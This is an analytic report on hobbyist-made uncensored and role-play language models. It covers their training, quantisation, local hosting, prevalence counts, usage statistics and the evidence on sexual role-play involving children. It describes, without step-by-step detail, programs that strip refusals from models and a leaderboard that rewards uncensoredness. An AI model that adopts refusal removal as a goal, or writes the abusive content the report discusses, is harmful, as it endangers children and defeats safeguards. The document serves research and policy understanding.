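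Latitude, the company behind AI Dungeon, gives the clearest account of how to make such text. In 2025 it released the weights of an adventure model, trained after players complained that other models didn't let them fail or die. AI Dungeon's *Wayfarer-12B* describes how Latitude had two language models play through scenarios from the game, one as narrator and the other as player. Neither had access to the other's instructions, so the player could surprise the narrator. Latitude ran each scenario with five types of player, and each run ended after about 8,000 tokens or when the main character died. Gryphe, who also made MythoMax, a favorite from the Llama 2 period, worked with Latitude on Wayfarer, so the hobby now partly overlaps with the business it broke away from.

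Machine-written training text is cheap and, unlike a novel, is already laid out as an exchange between a character and a user who interrupts. If a maker generates it with a commercial model over the internet, the company running that model receives every prompt and could notice requests for thousands of sex scenes. A maker who uses a downloaded model avoids this.

The drawback is that the new model picks up the old one's habits. Role-players often ask for a second or third version of a reply, which they call a swipe, and complain when the versions are nearly the same. Makers have tried several fixes.

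zerofata, in *G4-MeroMero-26B-A4B-gguf*, trained a smaller Gemma 4 model on about 35 million tokens at rank 128. Gemma took on the new style but seemed to lose intelligence quickly, so zerofata trained it hard anyway and then averaged the result 50/50 with Google's original to "heal the logic damage". By zerofata's own account, the swipes were no more varied than before.

A later and larger version used reinforcement learning, in which the software has the model write several replies, scores them and makes the better ones more probable. Featherless' *G4-MeroMero-v2-31B* (2026) describes training first on about 4,000 short stories, then reinforcement learning that penalized stock plot turns, and finally training on about 3,300 of the model's own role-play samples, with leading commercial-grade models as critics. The new version used one of these plot turns 66% of the time, compared with 99%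 for Google's original. These figures probably overstate the improvement, because the test was built around the same faults that the training penalized.

Other makers went back to human writing. ConicCat trained *Gemma4-GarnetV2-31B* on a set of books that can't be released because they are all under copyright, plus "a dash of a certain third owned archive", apparently a joking reference to the fan-fiction site Archive of Our Own. FriendliAI trained *Ministral 3 14B writer sft rp v3* on role-play between people, and reports that the model sounds more human and gives more varied replies but makes up facts slightly more often.

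ConicCat has also tried preference training, in which the software gets two versions of a passage, one marked as better, and adjusts the model's weights to make that version more probable relative to the other. For *Gleam-30B*, some pairs consisted of AI writing and a person's revision of it. Others paired a large Gemma model's role-play with a very small one's, so no human judge was needed. The training run took five hours on one data-centre card.

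These projects are small. BirdToast's training set had 5,725 samples, and its three role-play files supplied only about 6% of the tokens that counted towards the loss. Money still limits some makers, and hosting companies help pay for training. ArliAI paid for about 35 hours on two workstation graphics cards to train the role-play model described in Featherless' *G4-31B-Musica-v1* (2026). Sponsorship makes commercial sense for a host because it gains a new model to rent out.

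Most of these makers write far more about clichés, memory and staying in character than about sex. They tend to treat the absence of refusals as one feature among several. In *Cydonia-24B-v4.3-GGUF*, TheDrummer twice promises much better role-play from the new version of a popular role-play model, but also warns users that it "might refuse".

### How the community ranks them

The best-known ranking is the UGI (Uncensored General Intelligence) leaderboard. In *Intelligent vs Uncensored*, a user called Animus777 asked whether a high rank meant that a model was more intelligent or just less censored. The leaderboard's author conceded that "pretty much all" of the questions were about uncensoredness, which made intelligence hard to measure separately. *Next Leaderboard Update Plans. Open to suggestions* sets out the author's later plans to add other questions and to test each model both with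 and without an instruction to be uncensored.

Users also mix the scores to suit themselves. darkc0de, in *UGI Index*, gives a personal formula for choosing a model to run at home:

index = (3 × UGI + 2 × intelligence + 1 × writing) × willingness

The score multiplies willingness by everything else, so halving a model's willingness halves its score, however well it writes. Writing quality has the smallest weight among the other measures. The score may suit someone who wants an assistant that never refuses, but it is nearly useless to a novelist.

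Makers of role-play models rely more on testers. TheDrummer's chat server has more than 9,000 members, and the description of Cydonia quotes several who praise its plot twists, distinct voices in a group scene and recall of details from thousands of tokens earlier. The comments are specific, but TheDrummer chose which ones to include.

Ranking models by usage gives yet another order. OpenRouter passes requests on to many hosts, and its *Best Roleplay (RP) & Creative Writing AI Models by Usage* ranks role-play models by the tokens they processed in the past week. In December 2026 the leaders were general-purpose models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Hy4 flash, rather than hobbyists' fine-tunes. OpenRouter can't count what people run at home, so its list leaves out the users who care most about privacy.

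### Making the file small enough

A finished model is often too big for a home computer. Its size in bytes is the number of weights times the bits per weight, divided by eight. The third generation of Erebus has 13 billion weights, so it takes 26 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 6.5 gigabytes at 4 bits.

Published file sizes agree well with this arithmetic. The 16-bit file for hakurei's *lit-6B*, which has about 6 billion weights, is 12.1 gigabytes. An 8-bit copy of GPT-J, the model it came from, takes 6.18 gigabytes in hivemind's *gpt-j-6B-8bit*. TheDrummer's *Cydonia-24B-v3*, an earlier Cydonia with 24 billion weights, takes 47.2 gigabytes, which is more than any ordinary gaming card can hold.

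Quantisation shrinks the file by rounding the weights. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so the software divides the weights into small blocks and stores a scale for each block. If the weights in a block run from −0.8 to 0.7, the scale can be 0.1, and each weight becomes a whole number from −8 to 7. A weight of 0.234 becomes 2, which the program later reads back as 0.2. These errors are small and go in both directions, and at 4 bits the prose is usually only slightly worse. At 2 bits there are only four values and the damage is easier to notice, although one of Cydonia's testers was happy with a 2-bit copy.

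The scales take up space too, and the common 4-bit formats keep some of the more sensitive weights at higher precision. darkc0de's rule of thumb is 0.6 gigabytes per billion weights, or 4.8 bits per weight. By that rule, Erebus needs 7.8 gigabytes and Cydonia 14.4. The computer also needs memory for the conversation, and more as the conversation grows. A smaller file also makes the model run faster, because the computer normally has to read all the weights for every token it produces.

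Most home users download the result as a GGUF file. The team behind llama.cpp, a free program for running language models, introduced this format on 21 August 2023, according to TheBloke's *MythoMax L2 13B*. A GGUF file holds the weights and the other information a program needs to use them, such as how to split text into tokens. TheBloke converted models that other people had made, including MythoMax, with a grant from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Redistributors like him supply a large share of the files that people run. Some makers convert their own models, as KoboldAI did with *LLaMA2-13B-Erebus-v3-GGUF*, which carries Hugging Face's "Not-For-All-Audiences" label.

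### From the model hub to the screen

Three free programs are commonly used to run GGUF files at home. Llama.cpp does the calculations. KoboldCpp is based on llama.cpp and adds a writing screen in the style of KoboldAI. Ollama hides most of the technical settings. For Cydonia, Hugging Face gives a one-line command for llama.cpp and another for Ollama. Either command downloads the file and starts the model without an account name or proof of age.

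Hugging Face can see that someone at a certain internet address has downloaded Cydonia, but not what they do with it, because the model runs on the user's machine and the text never leaves it. Hugging Face therefore has no practical way to moderate what the user writes.

Many role-players add a separate interface, such as the popular SillyTavern, which stores the conversation, shows it as a chat and sends the text to whatever model the user has connected. The model may run elsewhere even though SillyTavern runs on the user's own computer, so a user can easily believe that a chat is private when it isn't. The 404 Media reporter's copy used OpenAI's models, so OpenAI received the whole conversation.

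The character comes from a character card, usually an ordinary picture file with text hidden in its metadata, where a camera would record the date. The text typically includes a description about a paragraph long, a few sample messages and a greeting that opens the scene. Anyone can write a card, and people share them on websites. The site operators can read and remove cards, but they don't see the conversation when a user downloads a card and runs it at home.

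Each time the user sends a message, the interface builds one long text containing the card, the conversation so far, the new message and the character's name, in that order. The model then continues the text. Because the card does not change the model's weights, this text is the model's only record of which character to play. Pygmalion's makers trained their model on almost exactly this layout, with the character's persona first and the dialogue after it.

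The card therefore uses up some of the limited space. The third generation of Erebus can take in 4,096 tokens at a time, so a detailed card of 1,000 tokens leaves about 3,000 for everything else. When that fills up, the interface usually drops the oldest messages but keeps the card, so the model still has the character's backstory but loses what the user said early in the conversation.

Users can also change how the software picks each token. A setting called temperature makes unlikely tokens more or less common. Another, min-p, excludes any token whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely token's. Latitude recommends a min-p of 0.025 for Wayfarer, so if the most likely token has a probability of 40%, every token below 1% is excluded. Role-players argue at length about these settings, which companies that run commercial chatbots usually choose for their users.

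### Who else can read the conversation

People without a good graphics card can pay to use a model on a company's servers. Featherless, for example, hosts the third generation of Erebus (*LLaMA2-13B-Erebus-v3*, 2024), and a user can connect SillyTavern to such a host in much the same way as to a model at home. Enterprise DNA, which tracks prices on OpenRouter, lists a version of Cydonia at $0.30 per million tokens sent and $0.50 per million received in autumn 2026. At those prices, a reply of 300 tokens in a conversation of 8,000 costs about a quarter of a cent, so a dollar buys nearly 400 replies.

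The host needs the text in readable form to run the model on it. If the request went through a service such as OpenRouter, that company handles the text too. Either company could add a content filter, keep records or close an account. Featherless publishes the settings its users most often choose for Erebus, so it evidently records at least those, though this doesn't mean it stores the stories.

KoboldAI's free option uses Google Colab, a service that runs the model on Google's servers. The program saves stories to the user's Google Drive by default. KoboldAI advises people who don't want this to download the story as a file instead. That keeps the saved copy off Google Drive, but Google's machines still process the text.

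In a volunteer computing network such as AI Horde, people lend their graphics cards to others, and a user's prompt goes to whichever volunteer is free instead of to a company. The volunteer's computer needs readable text, just as a company's server does, so the volunteer could read it. The network's operators can set rules and filter requests, but they can't supervise what happens on each volunteer's machine.

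Running the model at home removes all these parties if the user sets it up properly. Llama.cpp can work as a server, so someone can, for example, write on a phone while the model runs on a desktop computer. If the owner leaves that server open to the internet, other people may be able to read the prompts. In March 2025 the security company UpGuard (2025) found about 400 open llama.cpp servers at any one time, and 117 of the addresses it checked exposed their prompts. Most of those had only a test question or nothing. The three with by far the longest prompts were running elaborate erotic role-play, and UpGuard collected 952 different messages from two of them in a day without breaking into anything.

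UpGuard found few such servers, and they are weak evidence of how most people use these models. The search would not have found a properly configured home computer. Only the computer's owner sees the text, so only the owner can moderate it.

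## How many of these models are there, and how much are they used?

Three studies of Hugging Face, the largest model hub, found between about 8,600 and 12,200 unfiltered models. Most are probably copies of other models, and many have nothing to do with fiction. Researchers count the files that people upload and download because nobody can watch what people write on their own computers.

### Three ways of counting

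10a Labs published the most recent count in September 2026. The company searched Hugging Face for 55 terms, some of them Chinese or Japanese, and went through everything 15 prolific makers had uploaded. It used OpenAI's GPT-5 to sort the 17,727 results and reject false hits, which made up 30%. That left 3,471 original models, 8,164 compressed copies, 547 merges and 178 sets of training text, all published between January 2024 and early March 2026. Nobody checked a sample of GPT-5's decisions by hand, so the error rate is unknown.

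For *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj searched for 18 terms and by 9 September 2025 had found 8,608 repositories, the pages that each hold a model's files, under 1,303 accounts. His software excluded image generators and other programs that don't write text from this count, but it didn't check whether anyone had altered a model's refusals, so a role-play model with its refusals intact would count. He didn't separate originals from copies, but probably about half or more were copies, because 53.5% of the repositories held files in GGUF, the format that most home users run.

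In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin and colleagues relied less on labels. They started with 17,104 models and mapped which had been fine-tuned from which, on what text, and which were merges or compressed copies. They then read model descriptions, marked 1,218 models as uncensored and 1,218 as censored, and trained a neural network on these examples to classify the rest from each model's description and its neighbours on the map. One model's description didn't mention refusals, for instance, but it named a training set known to contain harmful text, which was enough to class the model as uncensored.

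By July 2025 this method had identified 11,598 uncensored models, of which 8,647 were compressed copies. The network correctly classified 98.9% of the models the researchers had labeled themselves, but these were easy cases because the models' descriptions already made clear whether they were uncensored.

| Study | Data up to | How it found models | Models | Compressed copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
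| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | Search terms, then links between models | 11,598 | 8,647 (75%) |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | Search terms only | 8,608 | Not separated; 4,609 repositories held GGUF files |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | Search terms, then sorting by GPT-5 | 12,182 | 8,164 (67%) |

Lin and colleagues found more models than Sokhansanj did two months later, mainly because they searched more widely and counted more kinds of model. They searched for terms including "NSFW" and "lewd", and for the names of 41 well-known model families. They counted any model without safeguards, including base models that never had any, so their list includes the original releases of GPT-J and Mistral-7B-v0.1.

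10a Labs used a narrower definition, and it left out Pygmalion-6B, MythoMax and the original Erebus because its data start in January 2024. But the data include several months of very fast growth that came after the other two studies.

Two studies separated compressed copies from other models. Excluding those copies, 10a Labs counted 4,018 originals and merges, and Lin and colleagues counted 2,951 models. These counts are closer than the studies' methods would suggest, though some of that agreement must be luck, since the periods and definitions differ. Three or four thousand distinct models is still a better estimate than any of the headline totals.

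### Why copies outlast the original

A compressed copy is a complete model that works without the original file. Deleting the original removes one page from one site, but copies remain under other people's accounts, on other websites and on the hard drives of everyone who has downloaded them.

10a Labs found an average of about 2.4 copies for every original, but the number varies a lot. One maker's 192 originals led to roughly 1,800 copies, more than nine each. Without that maker, the average is about 1.9, and some obscure models probably have no copies.

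The people who make the models and the people who copy them are mostly different. 10a Labs counted at least 1,055 makers, 61% of whom had published only one uncensored model, and at least 1,011 redistributors. Only 24% of the makers also redistributed. The copying is much more concentrated than the making, with three accounts responsible for 52% of all copies:

- mradermacher published 2,905 copies, or 36% of the total. Anyone can ask this account to convert a model, and its public request page has about 3,000 discussions.
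- Triangle104 published 936, or 11%, and chose models whose names or descriptions contained words associated with uncensoring.
- RichardErkhov published 364, or 4%. Only 6% of this account's output was uncensored, because its owner, a student, converts models of every kind and has published more than 26,000.

Triangle104's profile and models disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs collected its data. 10a Labs doesn't say whether the host or the owner deleted them. It reports that the 936 copies are still in circulation, and concludes that removing makers' pages does little to reduce supply.

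The first claim is plausible, but 10a Labs doesn't report how many of the 936 it could still find elsewhere. Triangle104 was a redistributor, so the case shows what happens when copies disappear while the originals may still be online. Anyone with the original can compress it again. A model would be much harder to find if its original and all its copies disappeared at the same time, but nobody seems to have tested this.

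Lin and colleagues searched five other hosting platforms for the models in their study and found 3,826 of them, or 33%. According to the model pages there, the files came from Hugging Face. No single host therefore controls the supply, but the other two-thirds were on none of the five platforms, so Hugging Face may have been the only large public source for many of them.

Copying also affects which models people use, because few programmers will bother with a public model that nobody has packaged. Ollama, the program that hides most of the technical settings, has its own catalogue of ready-packaged models. Of the 1,643 applications that 10a Labs examined, 43% mentioned Ollama in their instructions, while 14% mentioned downloading directly from Hugging Face. Dolphin, a family of uncensored models that is easy to get through Ollama, powered 30% of the applications.

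### Growth in 2025 and 2026

Lin and colleagues put the number of new uncensored models at 42 in April 2023 and 872 in March 2025, including copies. Sokhansanj saw growth slow around mid-2025 and suggested that developers were releasing fewer notable base models for hobbyists to alter.

Growth picked up again in November 2025, when people began using a free program that removes refusals automatically. 10a Labs counted about 89 new originals a month in the 22 months before then and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. Roughly 44% of the originals it counted date from that later period. The number of makers rose from about 640 to more than 1,055.

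The program may not account for the whole increase. 10a Labs traced 54% of new originals in early 2026 to it. The other originals averaged about 155 a month, still well above the earlier 89. Some of these may have come from the program too, since many makers don't say how they altered a model.

Monthly uploads, including copies, peaked at between 879 and 1,077 in early 2026. In May 2026 WYSU reported that Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models altered by one popular technique for removing refusals, compared with about 600 in 2024. No published count covers April to December 2026, but if makers kept publishing 338 originals a month, they would have added about 3,000 in that time and nearly doubled 10a Labs' total.

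These figures mostly describe models with their refusals removed. Story models may have grown much more slowly, because the new program doesn't help people train a model on fiction. None of the three studies reports the growth of story models separately.

### What download figures can show

Sokhansanj counted 43.1 million downloads across the 8,608 repositories in his study, though 837 of them had no download figures. *Economies of Open Intelligence*, an analysis of Hugging Face's download history up to August 2025, covers 851,000 models of all kinds and 2.2 billion downloads. If the two studies counted downloads in the same way, the models in Sokhansanj's study had about 2% of the total. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary model from the Chinese company Alibaba, had 38.4 million downloads by itself.

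Lin and colleagues report an average of 15,461 downloads per model, or about 179 million in total, four times Sokhansanj's figure. But around 40% of those downloads were of seven models that Mistral and EleutherAI had released themselves, including 20 million of Mistral-7B-v0.1. People use these seven models for many purposes, so the larger total is a poor measure of demand for uncensored models. The ten most downloaded models do include one well-known role-play model, Pygmalion-6B, with 3.0 million downloads.

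Download counts also don't measure how many people use a model, and Hugging Face doesn't publish how many different users downloaded each one. One person who rents a fresh cloud computer every day may download the same file 365 times a year. A company that downloads a model once and runs it for 10,000 customers adds only one download. Nobody knows which of these errors is larger.

A few accounts supplied most of the downloads in Sokhansanj's data. The five most downloaded accounts supplied 60.6% of all downloads, the top ten supplied 76.8% and the top 20 supplied 85.8%. One account, mradermacher, supplied 21.5%.

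The summary of his article wrongly attributes the 60% of downloads to the top 5% of accounts. Five percent of 1,303 accounts is 65, and the top 65 would include the top 20, so they would have at least 85.8% of the downloads. 10a Labs repeats the mistake and also wrongly describes the 60% as a share of models. The journal published a two-page correction to *Uncensored AI in the Wild* in January 2026, so the figures in the October 2025 article may not be final.

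Sokhansanj's figure for downloads of compressed models is probably much too low. He reports that these models made up 47.5% of repositories but only 10.1% of downloads, and concludes that people mostly download full-size models to modify them further. But mradermacher, whose uncensored uploads are mainly compressed copies, alone had more than twice that 10.1% share. Sokhansanj inferred compression from labels, treated unlabelled models as full-size and left out about a third of the repositories because their labels were unclear.

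### How much of this is fiction?

The answer depends heavily on whether one counts programs, models or websites.

10a Labs searched GitHub, a site where programmers publish code, for applications that use or recommend an uncensored model. Of the 1,643 it found, 76 were for explicit role-play and 16 for explicit storytelling, or 5.6% in total. In a similar search a year earlier, Lin and colleagues classed 14 of 229 applications (6.1%) this way. The similar results suggest that the figure is about right for GitHub.

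Most of the 92 projects that 10a Labs counted were small personal ones. They averaged 3.7 GitHub stars each (a star is roughly a public bookmark) and together had about 3% of the stars for all 1,643 applications.

10a Labs also classed 411 applications, or 25%, as explicitly malicious. These may overlap with the 92 erotic applications, so the counts don't show that crime is more than four times as common as erotica. The company's definition of malicious covers hacking, fraud and malware, but also "content that specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails", which could describe an erotic chatbot. The collection contained 257 cybersecurity tools and 9 dedicated malware generators, so even if all of them were malicious, at least 145 of the 411 were something else. 10a Labs doesn't say how many of the 92 erotic applications it classed as malicious.

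Lin and colleagues searched the models' descriptions and tags for the uses their makers advertised. They found 3,446 models advertised for explicit role-play (30% of the total) and 2,369 for explicit storytelling (20%). Many were advertised for both, so the percentages can't be added. Only 413 (about 4%) were advertised for help with offensive cybersecurity.

The share is highest among websites. The same researchers confirmed 52 web services running on uncensored models, and 37 of them (71%) offered explicit role-play. However, two of the seven directories they searched list only adult chatbots, which will have pushed the figure up.

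The low share on GitHub probably reflects what programmers need to build. Someone who wants erotic role-play at home can install SillyTavern or KoboldCpp and load any model into it, while someone who wants an uncensored model to sort documents or scan a network may have to write the program first. SillyTavern and KoboldCpp each count as one project at most, however many people use them.

The 30% figure counts copies as well as originals, and redistributors often keep the original's tags, so a popular role-play model can be counted many times. Tags also show only what makers chose to advertise. But this study's search was wide enough to find adult-fiction models, including KoboldAI's Shinen from 2022, that the other two could easily have missed. Its figure is the best available indication of what share of the models is meant for explicit fiction.

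A model labelled "uncensored" will not necessarily write a sex scene. Lin and colleagues put 55 harmful requests to 84 models that they had classed as uncensored. The models answered 69.3% of the requests overall, but only 39.8% of those about adult content, the lowest of 11 categories. Models with safeguards answered 15.0% of the requests about adult content. There were only five requests per category, and a question put to an assistant is very different from a prompt of half a page of fiction. None of the five categories of unsafe request in Sokhansanj's test covered sexual text.

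### What OpenRouter's traffic shows

The largest study of actual use is *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025). It analysed records of more than 100 trillion tokens that went through OpenRouter, the service that passes users' requests on to many hosts. The researchers work for OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.

They had records of which model handled each request and how long the text was, but not the text itself. To find out what people used the models for, they relied on labels OpenRouter had automatically attached to about 0.25% of requests since May 2025. The sample came from users who had agreed to share data in return for a discount. A Google program read up to the first 1,000 characters of each sampled request and assigned it to one or more subjects.

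Open-weight models of all kinds handled about a third of OpenRouter's traffic by late 2025. Role-play made up about 52% of the tokens these models processed, followed by programming with 15–20%.

Most of this role-play probably didn't involve hobbyists' models. The largest open-weight developer on OpenRouter was the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose general-purpose models processed 14.4 trillion tokens in 13 months. Role-play and casual chat often made up more than two-thirds of their use. In October 2025, Sokhansanj found only one uncensored model among 529 on OpenRouter. He may have missed role-play models that aren't labelled "uncensored", but general-purpose models clearly dominated. The 52% figure is therefore good evidence that people want role-play from open-weight models, but weak evidence about unfiltered ones.

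Role-play is also a broad category. Nearly 60% of its tokens were labelled as role-playing games, 15.6% as writers' resources and 15.4% as adult material. The 15.4% covers role-play on all models, including closed ones such as Anthropic's Claude, while the 52% covers only open-weight models, so the two are not directly comparable.

Suppose that adult material takes up the same share of role-play on both kinds of model. Then its share of all open-weight use is:

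0.52 × 0.154 ≈ 0.08, or about 8%

That assumption probably makes the estimate too low, since closed models tend to filter more. An upper limit comes from assuming that all the adult role-play went to open-weight models. They handled about 58% of role-play tokens in late 2025, so adult material would be about 27% of their role-play (0.154 ÷ 0.58) and 14% of their total use. In May 2025 they handled only about 30% of role-play, and the same calculation gives 27% of total use. The true figure is probably well below either limit, because closed models do write some erotica.

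The labels are another reason to think that 8% is too low, because the program assigns them from only the first 1,000 characters. In a role-play chat, those usually come from the character card, which may contain nothing sexual even if a sex scene begins 40 messages later. People writing erotica may also be less willing than programmers to share their data for a discount.

Other problems push the estimate up. A card may mention sex even if the conversation never becomes sexual. The analysis mostly leaves out requests that didn't fit any category, so 52% of the categorised tokens is a smaller share of all tokens. The adult label can also cover text that isn't fiction.

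The published versions of *State of AI* classify adult material differently. The PDF includes it in role-play, while the web version lists it as a separate category. If the researchers counted it separately when they calculated the 52%, multiplying the two figures is a mistake.

The 8% figure is a rough guess for 2025. Programming grew from about 11% to more than 50% of OpenRouter's total traffic during that year, so the share of role-play may well have fallen since.

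Token counts also exaggerate how much people write, because the software resends the conversation so far with every new message. In a chat with a 1,000-token card and 50 exchanges, each made up of a 100-token message and a 300-token reply, the user and the model write 20,000 tokens in total, but the model processes 560,000, or 28 times as many. One person with a long-running story can therefore use as many tokens as dozens of people who try a chatbot once. Programming tools resend text too, so this doesn't necessarily distort the comparison between categories, but it does mean that token counts can't be converted into numbers of users.

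### What nobody has measured

None of these studies measures private use on home computers. Aubakirova and colleagues note that people are especially likely to run small models (fewer than 15 billion weights) themselves. Small models are also the most common type of uncensored model. In 10a Labs' data, 41% of models had between 3 and 8 billion weights, and the most common size in Sokhansanj's data was about 8 billion. OpenRouter's figures are therefore least informative about the models that hobbyists are most likely to run.

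The number of people who use unfiltered models is also unknown. The available figures cover single services or communities, and there is no sound way to estimate a total from them. For example, Lin and colleagues report 14,000 active users for one paid erotic role-play service, based on its chat server. The download figures are consistent with either tens of thousands of users or millions.

None of these studies recorded users' ages. Aubakirova and colleagues know each account's billing country, but they don't report its owner's age. Requiring a card keeps some children off paid services, but free downloads don't require one. There is also no survey of users, so nobody can say what share of them are under 18.

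## What is known about sexual text involving children?

People have used community models to write sexual role-play about fictional children. Nobody knows how common this is, and there seems to be no study of whether it makes a person more or less likely to abuse a real child. People often cite evidence that the material exists as if it showed how common or dangerous it is. Many of the most alarming figures are about images, not text.

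The problem is older than most community models, since AI Dungeon players were generating such text with commercial models by 2021.

### What UpGuard saw on open servers

The best direct evidence comes from the open llama.cpp servers that UpGuard found in March 2025. Of the 117 that exposed their prompts, 50 showed a stock test question about physics and 44 showed nothing. Most of the others held quiz questions, public documents or standard analyses of software flaws. Three were running long erotic role-plays, each on a different community model with 70 to 72 billion parameters.

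UpGuard collected its 952 messages from two of these servers by reading the exposed text once a minute for 24 hours and removing duplicates. It counted scenarios by grouping messages that began with the same 100 characters, because the opening text normally describes the fictional character and the scene. There were 108 scenarios, and the longest had 150 messages. Five involved children, whose ages UpGuard gives as 7 to 12.

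This shows that people produce such text with community models, and that the models were writing it as well as receiving it. The count of scenarios is less exact, because two characters whose descriptions start with the same instructions would count as one scenario, and a user who edited the first line of a description would create a second. UpGuard also doesn't report how many of the 952 messages belonged to the five scenarios. Later accounts have exaggerated the scale. For example, *Incident 1020* in the AI Incident Database, a public register of AI failures, refers to "hundreds" of role-play scenarios.

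It is unclear who was using the servers. WIRED's *Sex-Fantasy Chatbots Are Leaking a Constant Stream of Explicit Messages* (2025) reports that the messages were in English, Russian, French, German and Spanish and contained no usernames. Greg Pollock, UpGuard's director of research, could not identify the operators but thought they might be individuals rather than companies. The five languages suggest that several people used the servers, perhaps through a small shared service. The equipment was also unusual for a hobbyist, because a model with 70 billion weights takes up about 42 gigabytes even after ordinary 4-bit compression, more than a single gaming card can hold.

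### Why 4.6% is not a rate

Five scenarios out of 108 is 4.6%. If the 108 were a random sample of all erotic role-play on community models, a standard formula would give the range of true rates that fit this result:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share, n is the number of scenarios, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 5/108 and n = 108, the interval is roughly 2% to 10%.

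But the scenarios came from only two servers, and people tend to return to the same subjects. A single user could have written all five. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of scenarios on each server and ρ measures how similar scenarios on the same server are. Suppose each server had 54 scenarios and ρ was 0.1, an invented but modest value. The divisor is 6.3, so the 108 scenarios contain about as much information as 17 independent ones, and the range widens to about 1% to 25%.

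The sample may be biased in ways that no formula can correct. The servers' owners had set them up carelessly, and someone who knew the text might be illegal would probably have taken more care, which would make 4.6% too low. But people who run such a large model may have more extreme tastes than those who briefly try a small one, which would make it too high. The figure is also a share of scenarios, not of people. It can't be applied to users of unfiltered models in general, and evidence from two servers is not enough to support Pollock's remark to WIRED that people are using language models to "mass-produce" such fantasies.

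### Character cards and platforms

For its report *Character Flaws*, the network-analysis company Graphika searched five of the busiest sites where people publish characters for others to talk to, using search terms suited to each site. Among characters active on 31 January 2025, it found more than 10,000 that their makers had directly labelled as sexualised minors or as taking part in sexual role-play involving minors.

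Nearly all of these were on one site, which mainly hosts character cards. It had 7,140 characters labelled as sexualised underage girls and around 4,000 labelled as underage and able to take part in abuse scenarios. Some may have had both labels. The other four sites had just over 100 between them.

The gap between the sites probably overstates the difference in what people do there, because the count for the four stricter sites is likely to be too low. An analyst can count such labels with a search on a site that allows them, but makers on a site that forbids them have a reason to disguise the character's age. Graphika found makers doing this with alternative spellings and coded terms.

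A label shows what a character is for but not what anyone wrote with it, and Graphika's analysts did not chat with any of these characters. Counters on several of the cards showed between 20,000 and 109,000 chats, so people were certainly opening them, although one person can open many chats and a model may refuse to write such text. Graphika does not say how many characters the main site has in total, so the share that the 10,000 represent is unknown.

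The report is also weak evidence about community models because users can load the same card into any model. Some makers advertised that their cards worked with commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and at least one listed a commercial model alongside a community one. Daniel Siegel, who co-wrote the report, told CyberScoop for its article *Anorexia coaches, self-harm buddies and sexualized minors* that many of the sites are small startups still working out how to deal with abuse.

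Fortune had earlier found that the most popular scenarios on one character site were text-based role-play of this kind. The site's founder said he did not moderate users' prompts but "heavily" moderated the pictures advertising the characters. One interviewee said Meta's release of its Llama weights had set off something like a gold rush. That connects the business to open-weight models, but it doesn't show that the business needed a hobbyist's fine-tune.

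People in the hobby disagree about where the limits should be. Graphika found that Reddit users broadly agreed that under-18s should be kept off adult character sites, but agreed less about fictional content. Some thought sexualised child characters went too far. Contributors to an anonymous message board, where people had long discussed making such characters, showed little concern.

### The Muah.ai breach

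In September 2024 a hacker stole the database of Muah.ai, a companion site that offered uncensored text chat, pictures and voice calls. 404 Media's *Hacked ‘AI Girlfriend’ Data Shows Prompts Describing Child Sexual Abuse* reported that in many instances users had tried to create chatbots that would role-play the abuse of children. The database linked the prompts to email addresses, many of which appeared to contain real names.

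The Muah.AI breach exposed 1.9 million email addresses, according to *Muah.AI Data Breach*, an entry on Have I Been Pwned, a service that tells people when their details have leaked. That figure covers all the addresses in the database, not just those of people who asked for sexual text involving children. Troy Hunt, who runs the service, wrote of "an enormous volume of requests" in *Weekly update 421*, but this is a description, not a count.

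It is also hard to say how much of this was text. Have I Been Pwned describes the prompts as instructions for generating images, while 404 Media describes them as instructions for chatbots. *Muah.AI*, by the Australian online safety regulator eSafety, refers to chat histories. The site offered both text and pictures, so each description could be accurate for a different part of the data. The prompts show what users wanted but not whether the site supplied it, and Kotaku's *AI Companion Site Hacked, Data Reveals Users Trying To Simulate Child Abuse* accordingly describes users as "possibly succeeding".

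It is unknown whether the site used a community fine-tune. The hacker told 404 Media that the site was "a handful of open-source projects duct-taped together", but this could refer to the website's software, the model or both. The breach is good evidence of demand on a commercial service. It also shows that users of such a site could be identified, which is much less likely for someone who runs a model offline at home.

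### Why hotlines count images and not text

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, runs Europe's largest hotline for finding and removing child sexual abuse imagery. Its analysts assess photographs and realistic pictures but not stories or chats, because their remit covers visual material, as IWF (2026) explains in a chapter on chatbots.

This affects even cases that seem to be about text. Between 1 June and 7 August 2025, the hotline confirmed 17 reports from a single chatbot website. IWF's *‘Disturbing’ AI-generated child sexual abuse images found on hidden chatbot website* (2025) describes characters that simulated sexual scenarios with children, but all 17 reports were for images displayed on the site. Of these, 94% were in the least severe of Britain's three legal categories. The IWF does not identify the language model behind the role-play.

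The much larger figures in circulation don't measure text. The IWF assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse in 2025. Of these, 3,443 were videos, up from 13 videos the year before. *A Core Demographic of People Who Love AI* (Tangermann, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the American clearing house for such material received more than 1.5 million AI-linked reports in 2025, up from 67,000 in 2024. It also relays an expert's estimate that people were using over 500 open models to make such material. Image reports could rise because of better image generators, more detection or a few large reporters, and none of those would show what people write with a story model.

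The absence of a hotline figure for text doesn't show that there is little of it. IWF analysts found people on dark-web forums avoiding Grok's image tool because using a large company's service might get them caught. If the same caution applies to text, those with the most to hide will prefer models they run on their own computers, where nobody can report them.

On 16 October 2025 Australia's regulator, eSafety, sent legal notices to four AI companion services about their practices from July to September. *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* sets out what eSafety asked. In March 2026 eSafety concluded that the services were not doing enough to stop users from generating child sexual exploitation material, and that most did not warn users that making or accessing it might be a crime. This is evidence of weak safeguards at four companies, but it doesn't establish how much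 material was produced or whether any of them relied on a hobbyist's model.

According to OECD's *Open-Source AI Models Exploited for Criminal Activities Due to Security Flaws* (2026), researchers at the security companies SentinelOne and Censys found criminals exploiting thousands of self-hosted open models, some with their safety features removed. The misuses listed include child sexual abuse material, scams and phishing. The entry, whose summary is labelled "AI generated", doesn't give a separate number for child sexual abuse material or distinguish text from images.

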